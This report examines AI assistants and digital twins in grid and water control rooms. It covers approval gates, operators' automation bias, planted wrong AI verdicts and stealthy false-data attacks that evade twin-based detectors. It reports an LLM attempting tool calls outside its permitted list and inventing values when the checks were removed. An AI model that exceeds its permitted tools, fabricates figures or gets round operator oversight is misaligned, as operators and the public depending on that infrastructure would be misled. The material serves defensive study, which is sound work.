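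The main language model was Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters and ran on the developers' own server. It ran all the tasks five times, for a total of 590 runs. It chose the right tools and arguments in 96.5% of the runs where this was scored, and completed 93.7% of all tasks. The software enforced the rules in every run. The model tried to call a tool outside the permitted list 15 times, and the software blocked each attempt.

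The developers then ran the tasks three times with each of four models, Mistral-Nemo and three larger ones from other companies. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, and the rules held in all 1,416 runs. Mistral-Nemo scored best, but the developers had written the instructions while working with it, so this isn't a fair ranking of the models. They also made Mistral-Nemo's output more random. At the most random setting, it chose tools correctly 91.9% of the time, down from 96.8%, and the rules still held.

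Only 180 of the 1,416 runs included an action that needed approval, so the total overstates the evidence on approval. Only 796 runs ended in an answer whose numbers could be checked. A small failure rate is still possible even though no failures occurred on this fixed set of tasks.

The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, which is too short for an operator to notice, so speed is no reason to leave them out. With one user, an answer took about two seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. With eight users at once, the typical wait rose to about seven seconds because the requests queued for the same model.

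### Removing the checks

To find out how much the layer contributed, the developers gave Mistral-Nemo the same tools without it. In all 45 runs where the model should have waited for approval, the action went ahead. This was almost inevitable, since nothing else in the system would have requested the operator's approval, but it confirms that the layer, not the model, had been holding actions back.

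They also switched off one check at a time, on the tasks most likely to need it:

| Check switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| Argument check | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through |
| List of permitted tools | All 9 requests for other tools got past this point, then failed because no such tools existed |
| Approval gate | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
| Step limit | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, and one made 14 tool calls |

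The checks don't substitute for one another. When the approval gate was off, for example, the argument check still worked, but it let the unapproved actions through because their arguments were valid.

When the developers removed the whole layer, only 39.2% of the model's answers contained numbers that the evidence fully supported. In 30 runs where the data were missing, the model made up values. This comparison overstates the effect of checking the numbers, because the developers also gave the model raw output instead of summaries and told it to answer directly. When they removed only the summaries and the check on the model's text, 9 of 132 runs (about one in fifteen) still gave the operator unsupported numbers.

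In another comparison, the developers kept the layer but replaced the language model with a simple program that picks a tool by looking for set words in the question. The rules held again. The program completed 77.4% of the routine tasks, against 92.5% for the language model over the same number of runs. Nearly all the program's failures were on tasks that needed two tools, because it could pick only one. On routine tasks that needed a single tool, it succeeded in 144 of 150 runs (96%), compared with 235 of 250 (94%) for the language model in the main test.

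The tasks probably make the simple program look better than it would in real use. The developers generated them from templates, so only 87 of the 118 requests have distinct wording, and the twelve tasks with several steps all use the same two tools in the same order. Real operators would phrase their questions in more ways. Even so, a utility with only a few standard questions might do as well with a menu, which avoids the risk of misreading a request.

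### What the gate was guarding

The approval gate covers a simulation and two forecasts, none of which can open or close a breaker. Running one without permission might waste some computing time or leave an unwanted entry in a database. The twin takes its data from a European electricity data platform, the Greek grid operator and a weather service. It sends no commands to the grid, so by a strict definition based on data flow it is a digital shadow.

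The same token and audit record could guard a switching command, but they wouldn't be enough, because a permitted tool with valid arguments can still overload a line. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) therefore uses a digital twin to simulate each switching, generation or load-shedding command on a small test grid before releasing it.

The Greek twin would also need to be much closer to the real network. It has 35 buses and 46 lines, while the website of IPTO, the company that runs the grid, lists 378 substations and 12,000 kilometres of overhead lines. A bus in a model isn't the same as a substation, and engineers often merge parts of a network to simplify it, but a model this small must leave out a great deal. The twin also divides the country's measured demand equally among its 20 loads, however many people and factories each one represents. The total is therefore right, but the flow on any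 particular line could be far off.

Mylonas and colleagues write that earlier work established the numerical accuracy of the twin's services, citing two papers. *Facilitating AI and System Operator Synergy* (Mylonas, Georgoulakis and Foti, 2024) presents forecasts of Greece's total demand. Actual demand in 2023 fell within the forecast range about 98% of the time. *Active Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* (Leskovec, Mylonas and Kenda, 2025) describes a program trained to predict whether the network could withstand the loss of any one line or generator. It was right about 92% of the time, but the correct answers came from a simulator of the same 35-bus network, so the figure measures agreement with the simulator, which could be wrong about the real grid.

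Neither test compares simulated line flows or bus voltages with measurements from the real network. An operator who sees "98%" can therefore be confident that a solver produced the figure, but has little evidence that the real line is near its limit.

### An approval is not a judgement

The test program approved the proposals automatically in place of a working operator. The tests could show that the software waits for an approval and then does what the approved request specifies, but not that a person would approve the right proposals.

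Twelve of the tasks were ordinary requests for an action that needed approval. In 3 of their 60 runs in the main test, the request named two lines but the model's proposal included only one. The software still held these proposals for approval, as the rule requires. Suppose this happens with the question about lines 12 and 15, and the operator approves the proposal without noticing that line 15 is missing. The solver simulates the loss of line 12 alone and finds no overloads. Every figure on the screen is correctly computed and labelled, and the audit record shows a valid approval. The operator concludes that the grid can cope without both lines, although the solver never simulated that case.

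Mylonas and colleagues plan to study operators next, in a simulated control room where the same people use the dashboard alone and with the assistant. They intend to measure how long operators take, how many errors they make, whether they trust the assistant too much or too little, and whether they notice when an answer comes from the wrong source.

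## Do operators catch wrong recommendations?

An approval gate stops a wrong proposal only if the operator notices the error, and experiments suggest that people often don't. In one trial, an AI system wrongly told professional security analysts that a malicious email was harmless. They overlooked the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Few experiments have tested how people who run power grids or water systems respond to deliberately wrong advice, so much of the evidence comes from related kinds of work.

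### Why a careful person can miss an error

Even diligent operators can develop automation bias. If the software has been right 200 times in a row, checking it again feels like wasted effort, and the operator has other things to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias has led people in settings such as aviation to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

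At the pumping station, an operator might approve an unnecessary pump stop because the software recommends it. Or the level sensor might stick at a normal reading, the twin might fail to detect it, and the operator might never check the flow meters. An approval gate can't help in the second case because there is no recommendation to review.

A person who only monitors can also lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. An operator who has adjusted a pump by hand all evening knows that the town is drawing more water than usual, while one who has watched software do it may know only that no alarm has sounded. The operator who only watched would have to work out what had happened that evening before judging an unusual recommendation.

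Too many alarms at once, which engineers call an alarm flood, can have a similar effect. When a pump fails, the control room may receive alarms for low flow, low pressure, a falling tank level and a lost connection within a minute. Each alarm is correct, but with so many, operators can miss the one that explains the rest.

Operators who rarely control the pumps themselves gradually lose skill. They forget how fast the tank responds, become slower at taking over, and lose the sense of what is normal that would help them spot a bad recommendation.

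### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers see people as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. They also have to take over when the automation fails, usually in abnormal conditions and with skills that have faded from lack of use. The rest of the time they must monitor the automation, and people are bad at concentrating on a display where almost nothing happens.

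Bainbridge also found it ironic that companies install software because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator can't repeat a calculation based on thousands of readings, so they can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most investment in operator training.

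A human-in-the-loop twin avoids some loss of operator skill when operators have to compare responses and choose one, because this gives them practice they wouldn't get from repeatedly clicking "approve".

Later researchers turned the argument into a prediction known as the lumberjack model. The more a system automates, the better people should perform in routine operation and the worse they should perform when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators who did realistic tasks in a nuclear plant simulator. As the title says, the trade-off was absent. They also considered the earlier evidence for it weak where complex work was concerned. Bainbridge identified a real risk, but more automation doesn't necessarily make a skilled crew worse at handling failures. (An automation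 failure may also be easier to see than a plausible recommendation that happens to be wrong.)

### Planting wrong verdicts

The trial with security analysts comes closest to the operator's situation. Employees report suspicious emails, and analysts decide which ones are malicious. Utilities depend on this work too, since the intruders in Ukraine apparently got in through email attachments. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent made by Microsoft, his employer, with 167 outside analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 real emails. Of the analysts, 52 worked without the agent and 56 saw its verdicts and reasons. For the other 59, the agent put likely threats first, but they weren't told that an AI was involved.

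The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed its verdict on some of them and attached a plausible explanation to each. Every analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" ones and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct, which was true of their queue.

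| Agent's verdict | What the percentages count | Analysts with verdicts | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analysts who judged the email correctly | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Analysts who judged the email correctly | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analysts who judged the email wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Analysts who judged the email wrongly | 46% | 17% |

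A false all-clear almost tripled the share of analysts who missed the threat, from about 9 of 52 to about 26 of 56. These counts are small because each analyst saw only one such email, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

A false alarm from the agent had no clear effect on the analysts' judgments. More than half the analysts agreed with it, but this isn't clear evidence of blind trust, because almost half of the analysts without AI misjudged the same emails. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as trusting AI advice when one would have decided better alone. By that definition, an experiment needs a comparison group to measure over-reliance.

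Bono concludes that analysts didn't rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts, noting that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than analysts without AI did. That is encouraging, but the trial was so small that it could easily have missed a 15-point rise in wrongly confirmed alarms.

The agent also reduced false alarms. Analysts working alone wrongly flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless emails, while those who saw the agent's verdicts flagged 14%. In a queue with 19 of these emails, each analyst with verdicts would raise about four fewer false alarms but miss 0.29 more threats, which is about 14 false alarms prevented for each additional miss. The agent is therefore worth using if a missed threat does less than 14 times the harm of a false alarm, which may be true for junk mail but seems unlikely for an intruder in a pump controller.

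It was sensible for the analysts to agree with the agent. They knew that a "not malicious" verdict was right 95% of the time, and their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. But an analyst who always accepted that verdict would miss every malicious email the agent had wrongly cleared.

### Should people stop checking the all-clears?

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so no analyst sees them. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and that checking them takes a lot of time. With the agent's perfect record on the original emails, analysts using this method found 6.5 times as many threats per minute as those without AI, or about three times as many under his most pessimistic assumptions.

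His figures also allow a less comfortable reading. The analysts still caught 54% of the threats that the agent had missed. Suppose the agent finds 80% of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's own measurements. Analysts who see only the emails it flags will then catch about 70% of all threats, because they wrongly dismiss some of the flagged ones. If they also checked the all-clears, they would catch about 81%. The extra checking would take up roughly three-quarters of their time. (The paper gives its times in seconds, but they only add up as minutes, with a full queue taking about 50.)

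For a utility, the answer probably depends on the type of alert. The utility could let the software close routine email reports but have a person check every unexplained login to a controller, which should be far rarer.

### Does expertise protect people?

Few studies test infrastructure operators, so evidence from other fields is useful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Many of the nine recruited people online for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI.

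This offers control rooms little reassurance, because Bono's participants were professionals who did a familiar task and earned more for getting it right. Expertise may help but not be enough, particularly when the wrong recommendation is an all-clear.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. A remedy that only makes operators more suspicious could therefore do harm by making that mistake more frequent. The experiment didn't test whether participants overlooked problems that the AI had failed to mention.

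The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure causes automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

The AI4REALNET project could eventually provide figures on how many wrong recommendations operators catch in power grids, railways and air traffic control. So far, papers by Leyli-abadi et al. and Mussi et al. describe what good decision support should do in these fields, but neither measures how many errors operators catch.

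### Noticing a false reading without advice

An operator who doesn't trust the software's advice has to rely on the plant itself. *Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations for systemic resilience assessment in cyber-socio-technical systems* (Simone, Bortolini and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people take to notice falsified sensor readings. Participants worked at a university test plant in Ancona, Italy, which imitates gas extraction with water and air. "Human-hardware-in-the-loop" means that the simulation included real people and equipment. A motion sensor recorded where the participants went, and a computer model filled in the missing data whenever the plant shut itself down for safety.

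One simulated attack made the tank's level sensor read too low, so the automatic controller closed the outlet valve and the tank began to fill. Participants had to notice the discrepancy, switch off the automatic control, shut the plant down, recalibrate the sensor and restart. A second attack made the tank's pressure sensor read too low, so the controller trapped air in the tank and the real pressure rose.

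| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the false level | 262 seconds | 434 seconds |
| Average time to notice the false pressure | 238 seconds | 289 seconds |

Experts noticed the problem sooner, but both groups then took about the same time to fix it, about 31 seconds for the first attack and 27 minutes for the second. The experts' three-minute lead hardly matters at a tank that takes four hours to overflow, but it did matter at the test plant, where novices who took longer than about 350 seconds to notice the false pressure had clearly worse results.

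The experts often found the fault by combining several sources of information, some of which weren't on the screen. Simone and colleagues suggest adding the missing information to the display, for example by showing a tank level calculated from the flow rates beside the measured level. A twin can do this, as the residual in the tank example shows.

These results call for caution. An "expert" was anyone with more than a year's experience at the test plant, so the participants weren't necessarily professional operators, and the paper doesn't state how many there were. Its probability values come from 500 simulated combinations of recordings from the same few people, so the evidence isn't as overwhelming as those values suggest. The participants also received no recommendations, so the study measures how well people detect a false reading, but not whether they would still detect one when software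 indicated that all was well.

### What failure does to judgement

*Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's judgement changes with experience. Fifty-one members of the public, none of them professional dispatchers, played a web-based game about a flooding subway. In each round, players saw the water levels at two stations, estimated the hidden level on the track between them, and decided whether to let a train through. They had 20 seconds for both steps. Players lost 10 points for stopping a train and 50 for trapping one. The game had ten episodes of up to ten rounds each, and an episode ended early if a train became trapped.

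Players' average error in estimating the water level fell from about 30% to 22% by the sixth episode, but they were also trapping more trains. In the seventh episode, 44 or 46 of the 51 players trapped a train (the paper gives both counts), and their estimates became less accurate and too high. The share of decisions that matched the mathematically best choice fell from 49% in the fifth episode to 37% in the eighth, then recovered to 45% by the tenth.

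Lou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence followed by overcorrection, with players who had just trapped a train becoming too afraid to let the next one through. They also ran a computer model that learns from remembered outcomes but has no emotions, and its estimates kept improving in the seventh episode while the players' got worse.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. An episode ended when a train became trapped, so players made all their estimates for the seventh episode before they saw that episode's failure. They also trapped the most trains just when they were overestimating the water, which is strange because overestimating should have made them more careful. The drop in the eighth episode fits the explanation better. Operators may well become too cautious after an accident, but this game is weak evidence for it. Players also received no AI advice, so the game can't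 show how they would treat a recommendation.

Lou and colleagues propose a "Cognitive Digital Twin", a version of their model that would run alongside a dispatcher and warn when the dispatcher's choices differed from the model's. The players and the model agreed on at most 63% of decisions, so a dispatcher would get many warnings that meant little, and each would be another piece of automated advice to check.

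### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to give operators fewer things to look at. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested this in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), using a simulated formaldehyde plant and 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group saw every alarm, while another had the less critical ones filtered out. Filtering made little difference in two simple scenarios. In the third, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The group with filtered alarms failed significantly less often.

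The result is plausible but not well established. Amazu and colleagues made 31 statistical comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would look significant by chance. The group with filtered alarms also set the cooling less accurately. In all three scenarios the fault was in the plant, not the advice, so fewer alarms helped people control a reactor, which isn't quite the same as helping them catch a bad recommendation.

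Filtering saves the operator time but can hide threats. In Bono's trial, more than three-quarters of the gain in threats found per minute came from removing the supposedly harmless emails, and any threat among them would have gone unseen.

Software can also save time by collecting evidence for a person to judge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security centre. The assistant gathers information from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst decides. Two researchers in the centre used it until they felt comfortable relying on it to close cases. Experienced analysts could then choose to use it for four months. Feeling comfortable with a tool doesn't show that users catch its mistakes, and neither do ratings of trust and information overload like those the PRAETORIAN project collected.

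### Showing alternatives and uncertainty

Showing an operator only "slow the pump" encourages approval. If the screen also shows that the cause could be a false reading or a leak, and what would result from each response, the operator can compare the options. GridOptions, the control-room tool described earlier, takes this approach, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues provide no operator data showing that it helps.

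Explanations alone are a weak safeguard. Bono's agent gave a reason for every verdict, including the wrong ones, and the reasons sounded convincing because he had chosen them to fit the email. With a rival explanation, the analyst would at least have known what else to look for. But rival explanations take longer to read. With two causes and three responses, the operator has six forecasts to consider instead of one. If each takes 20 seconds, the five extra forecasts add 100 seconds, which is negligible for the tank but adds up to 50 minutes if 30 sites need decisions at once. And if the true cause isn't on the list, a longer list may only make the operator more confident.

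A statement of uncertainty takes a few seconds to read, but almost half of the analysts in Bono's study missed the threat even though they knew the agent's general error rates. The study had no group that saw the verdicts without the error rates. The warning may therefore have helped a little, but analysts can't tell from an average error rate which verdict to doubt.

A statement about the specific decision should be more useful. In the tank example, the screen could warn that a small rise in the town's demand would change the recommendation, so the operator would know which meter to check. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of warning.

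### Asking for the operator's judgement first

The software could hide its recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgement. An operator who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent view. If the operator and the software disagree, someone has to find out why. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include a similar interface in their framework, which requires people to reflect or contribute, but they present it as an untested design idea.

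*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a way to measure automation bias by counting how often a person makes a correct first judgement and then drops it because of wrong advice. A utility that records first judgements could also calculate this from its own files, once it knows which decisions were right.

Asking operators to write down their own judgment before they see the recommendation need not cause much delay. In Ko and Lin's system, a simulation took almost three minutes on average, and an operator could use that time to record the likely cause and a preferred response. But people may then defend their first answer against better advice, and the West Point experiment suggests that rejecting good advice is already common. For frequent small decisions, operators would soon complete the extra step without much thought.

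The effort of disagreeing matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The task was labelling data, which is very different from control-room work, but the lesson is easy to apply. If approving a proposal takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, operators save time by approving. The utility could ask for a short reason in both cases, or for none until the emergency is over.

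### Planting errors on purpose

Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", in which an organisation plants mistakes in AI advice to see whether people notice them. They argue that such drills should become standard practice and work through an example from healthcare, but they don't show that drills improve performance. Bono's trial shows that planting mistakes can at least reveal a problem that ordinary use would hide, because his agent made no real mistakes on the emails he had.

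At the pumping station, the software might occasionally propose stopping the pump during a simulated leak. The approval gate would have to detect the drill and block the command even if the operator approved it. The utility would also have to suspend drills during a real incident so that nobody has to wonder whether an alarm is genuine.

A five-minute drill each month would take each operator an hour a year, but twelve results are too few to estimate one person's detection rate precisely. An operator who catches 9 of 12 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The utility would learn more by pooling all its operators' results, which would also make the drills feel less like an exam.

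Running too many drills with planted errors would change the operator behavior they are meant to measure. If the software is normally wrong once in 100 proposals and the utility adds five planted errors to every 100, operators will see wrong advice almost six times as often. They will probably become more alert, but they may also start to reject good proposals. Staff therefore need to track how often operators reject good proposals as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

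### Practising without the software

Bainbridge's argument most directly supports giving operators practice without the aid, either on the real plant in calm conditions or on a copy of the twin with its recommendations switched off. They would have to read the meters, work out the cause and choose a response alone, which should maintain both their manual skill and their sense of what is normal.

The experts at the Ancona plant noticed false readings sooner than the novices, but this is only indirect evidence that training helps. Simone and colleagues didn't train anyone and measure the improvement, and people who stay at a plant for more than a year may differ from newcomers in other ways. They also warn that experience can make people rigid. Some novices who took more than ten minutes to notice the false level kept the water flowing about as well as colleagues who noticed it much sooner,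 perhaps because the automatic controllers kept the rest of the plant stable in the meantime.

Two hours of practice a month would take a little over 1% of an operator's working year. It would also require paying someone to cover the shift and someone to write the scenarios. The scenarios should include cases where nothing is wrong, because operators will learn to expect an attack if every session contains one, while nearly every alarm at a real station has some other cause.

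## What happens when the twin is wrong or under attack?

In the trial with security analysts, the agent's verdicts were sometimes wrong, but an analyst who doubted one could read the actual email and decide. An operator who doubts a twin's recommendation may have only the twin's own charts to check it against, and studying them carefully doesn't help if they are wrong too.

A twin can go wrong because its model leaves out some of the physics, its settings no longer match the equipment, data arrive late or not at all, or someone has falsified the data. Only the last requires an attacker, but any of these faults can produce a wrong proposal that looks plausible and a screen that supports it.

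### How each error reaches the operator

The tank's twin can forecast the level but doesn't model pressure. Stopping a pump suddenly can cause a pressure surge and burst the main. The software might still propose a sudden stop, and nothing on the operator's screen would indicate the danger. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), report IR 8356 from the US standards institute NIST, adds that a twin built after the plant may omit details that nobody can inspect, such as the source code of commercial software.

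A twin's settings can become wrong as equipment wears. Voas and colleagues give the example of a metal part that develops hairline cracks with use while its twin still represents it as new. Suppose the station's pump has worn and delivers 10% less water than its speed implies, and the twin calculates the flow from the speed. The operator slows the pump until the screen shows 80 cubic metres an hour, but the tank receives only 72. If there is a leak, the tank reaches its minimum in 4 hours 10 minutes instead of the 5 hours forecast on the screen.

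Late data shift the whole forecast later. Suppose there is no leak and the level reading arrives an hour late, but the software treats it as current. At nine o'clock the twin starts from the eight o'clock level of 3.0 metres, although the real level is 3.4. The forecast overflow moves from 1:00 to 2:00 a.m., and the deadline for sending a technician moves from 12:20 to 1:20, when the tank is already overflowing. If readings stop arriving and the display keeps the last value, the operator sees a flat line, as with a stuck sensor. A timestamp beside each reading lets the operator spot both problems, provided the clocks agree.

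Falsified data can imitate any of these errors, at a time and in a direction that suits the attacker.

### How a false reading can pull the twin along

The false reading in the original tank example was easy to notice because it opened a gap of 0.4 metres in an hour. A smaller error is harder to notice because the software corrects the twin with each new reading. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that these corrections stop modelling errors from building up. However, they also pull the twin towards a false measurement.

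Suppose the level sensor reports 3 metres, give or take its usual noise, whatever the real level is. The pump delivers 92 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 80, so the real level rises by 0.12 metres an hour, or 0.01 metres between the twin's five-minute updates. At each update, the twin predicts this rise and then, with a gain of 0.25, moves its estimate a quarter of the way back towards the false reading. The estimate settles at 3.03 metres and the residual at 0.04 metres, below the sensor's normal noise of 0.05 metres. The tank overflows after about 17 hours, with the twin still showing 3.03 metres.

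Software that adds up small residuals would detect that this one persists but couldn't identify the cause. An inflow meter that reads 12 cubic metres an hour too high would produce the same residual even if the tank were safe. With typical errors of 5%, the two flow meters together could easily be out by half that amount, so a faulty meter is a plausible explanation.

### When the recommendation and the evidence share a fault

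Ten hours into this example, the real level is 4.2 metres and the software proposes leaving the pump as it is. The operator looks at the level chart, the forecast and a comparison with a slower pump. All three start from the twin's figure of 3.03 metres. If the operator asks for another simulation, or for three options instead of one, the twin produces more results from the same wrong level. A system that labels the source of its numbers, like the one on the Greek grid twin, would correctly trace each figure to the twin but would not show that the twin is wrong.

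Human review is a much weaker safeguard when the operator sees only the data that caused the twin's error. Suppose 5% of the twin's proposals are wrong, and an operator with separate evidence notices four out of five of them. Review then cuts wrong actions from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. If the operator has no separate evidence, the figure stays close to 5 in 100, and a utility that counts the review as an independent safeguard would underestimate its risk of wrong actions about fivefold.

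A fault that affects both the plant and its twin may start with a supplier rather than a sensor. Spirito, Ly and Veretennikov (2023), in *Attack Surface Analysis of the Digital Twin*, a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, warn that if one supplier provides both the plant's systems and the twin, an attack through that supplier could affect both.

The screen can help the operator find separate evidence by listing the sensors that a recommendation depends on. If every forecast depends on one level sensor, the operator can test them all with one call to a technician at the tank.

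The twin can sometimes be the second source of evidence. *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* (2023) describes an approach that helps remote operators judge whether the information they receive is valid and whether the reactor can carry out their commands. The twin adds little to that judgement if all its data come over the same link as the operators' information.

### Why the twin becomes a target

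A plant may have thousands of separate sensors and controllers, and Voas and colleagues note that their number can stop an attacker from getting a broad view or full control. A twin brings their data together, and sometimes their controls too. An attacker who takes over the twin could see the whole plant and use controls that are easier to understand than the raw signals. They could also make the twin show the operator a normal plant while they damage the real one.

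If an attacker can't bypass the operator's approval, they can't use the twin to control the pumps directly. A compromised twin that only gives advice is therefore less dangerous than one that runs the pumps, but an attacker who controls what the operator sees can still try to get a harmful command approved.

A twin that cannot send commands still holds information worth stealing. To forecast when a hospital will run out of water, the twin needs data on the hospital's water reserve and the services the hospital depends on. A regional twin may hold such details for dozens of sites, and a thief could use them to work out where an attack would do the most harm. The hospital could share less, for example by reporting only whether it has more than six hours of water, but the forecasts would be less precise.

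Linked twins can also pass errors to each other. Voas and colleagues suggest checking whether one twin's output is acceptable before another uses it. Such a check would reject a negative flow, but probably not a false but plausible tank level, such as 3 metres.

### The Idaho scenarios

In July 2022, Idaho National Laboratory tested a twin of MAGNET, a test rig for very small reactors that contains no nuclear fuel. The twin predicted undesirable conditions and adjusted the controls by itself. A year later, Spirito and colleagues examined how attackers might exploit similar twins at working reactors. Their scenarios are hypothetical, despite the words "attack demonstration" in the report's subtitle, and they left the simulations to future research.

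In one scenario, tampered sensors report slightly false pressures over a long period. These readings shift the twin's baseline for normal operation, and the reactor runs beyond its components' recommended limits until staff have to shut it down. In a second, intruders copy a twin hosted in the cloud, practice their attack on the copy, and then seriously damage the real plant. In a third, attackers interrupt the twin's wireless data. The operators switch to manual control, and the plant loses some output but is not significantly damaged.

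The twin controls the reactor by itself in these scenarios, so they are harsher than anything that should happen with an approval gate. But an operator who approved each small adjustment might also miss the shifting baseline, because each step would look normal compared with the one before. Spirito and colleagues suggest that people periodically compare the readings with the components' specifications, which don't shift.

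The third scenario ends best because the operators know at once that the twin has failed and have a procedure for it. But Spirito and colleagues invented the outcomes, so the scenarios can't show how likely such attacks are. For an experimental study, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, researchers at Idaho and the Georgia Institute of Technology built a testbed that imitates a reactor's digital instruments.

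### What tests with bad data have measured

In the *BALLAST* trials with corrupted data, the attacker altered stored records used to retrain the twin, so the results don't show what false live readings would do. (The paper reports 100 trials, which can't yield a rate of exactly 78.5%, so that figure may be an average of some kind.)

In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) studied late and missing data using recordings from the SWaT water treatment plant, the HAI industrial control environment and the simulated BATADAL water network. Their software trains a twin on normal operation, adds up its prediction errors and raises an alarm when they persist. They delayed the twin's data by ten time steps, and some readings could also go missing.

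| Data set | Attacks detected, good data | Attacks detected, degraded data | Average delay in time steps, good / degraded | False-alarm rate, good / degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 22 / 26 | 1.38% / 1.65% |
| HAI | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 / 44 | 0.48% / 1.67% |
| BATADAL | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 / 12 | 0.50% / 1.67% |

Kampourakis and colleagues conclude that moderately degraded data don't prevent detection and can even make attacks easier to see. The results could also mean that, with degraded data, the software raises alarms about as often as it can, whether or not there is an attack. Each alarm lasts 10 steps, and the software then waits another 50 before it can start a new one, so it can start at most one alarm every 60 steps, a rate of 1.67%. With degraded data, the false-alarm rate was at or just below that maximum on all three data sets.

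So the software seems to have raised alarms almost as often as its settings allowed, whether or not there was an attack. An attack counted as detected if any alarm occurred during it, so constant alarms would "detect" almost every attack longer than 60 steps, but an operator would soon ignore them.

### What each defence can miss

The most direct defence is a second sensor to measure the level. Spirito and colleagues recommend one that uses a different physical principle from the first, so that the same fault is less likely to affect both. It doesn't need to be very accurate. In the example, the false reading is wrong by 1.2 metres after ten hours, which a sensor with a typical error of 0.2 metres would reveal.

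When two sensors disagree, the operator knows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites research showing that software can recover a system's true state if attackers have corrupted fewer than half of the measurement channels. A set of three level sensors could therefore outvote one false reading, unless an intruder can reach all three through a shared network. Voas and colleagues suggest a similar vote among independently built twins. This protects against modelling mistakes, but twins that use the same false sensor reading will calculate the same wrong level.

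Plausibility checks, which test readings against physical laws, must tolerate some ordinary error. The water-balance check in *BALLAST* allows a mismatch of 0.35 cubic metres an hour, about 14% of its plant's normal inflow. For the town pump, which usually moves 120 cubic metres an hour, 14% is about 17, so a check with that tolerance would miss the mismatch of 12 in the example. A tighter limit would catch it but raise more false alarms.

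An attacker can also falsify several readings so that they agree. The pedestrian-flow paper cites a study of water networks in which an attacker who knew only about the targeted sensors could inject false data that was consistent with the conservation of water and went undetected for long periods. *BALLAST* doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the readings and the command records together. It excludes this case because the attacker would need access to both the stored data and the control logic. The intruders in Ukraine had more than six months to explore the companies' networks, so a utility can't safely assume that nobody will gain that access.

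Physical watermarking is one defence against such attacks. The software makes small, secret changes to the plant's operation and checks whether the sensor readings change as expected. This is slow at the tank, because changing the pump's flow by 10 cubic metres an hour for half an hour moves the level by only 0.05 metres, which is no more than the sensor's noise.

A one-way data link, often called a data diode, is hardware that lets readings leave the plant but lets nothing back in. An intruder who takes over the twin can't use that link to reach the pump. But the link can still carry false readings to the twin. Approved commands also have to reach the plant another way, perhaps through an operator who types them into the SCADA system.

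Software can use signatures to verify that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. Voas and colleagues recommend checking the integrity of data even when the connection is encrypted. They also suggest keeping copies of the twin offline and publishing a digital fingerprint of its definition, so that staff can recognise a tampered version. Signatures wouldn't have helped in Idaho's first scenario, because the sensors produced the false values and would have signed them. Spirito and colleagues say that some connections may be too time-critical for cryptography, though this hardly matters for a tank that reports every five minutes.

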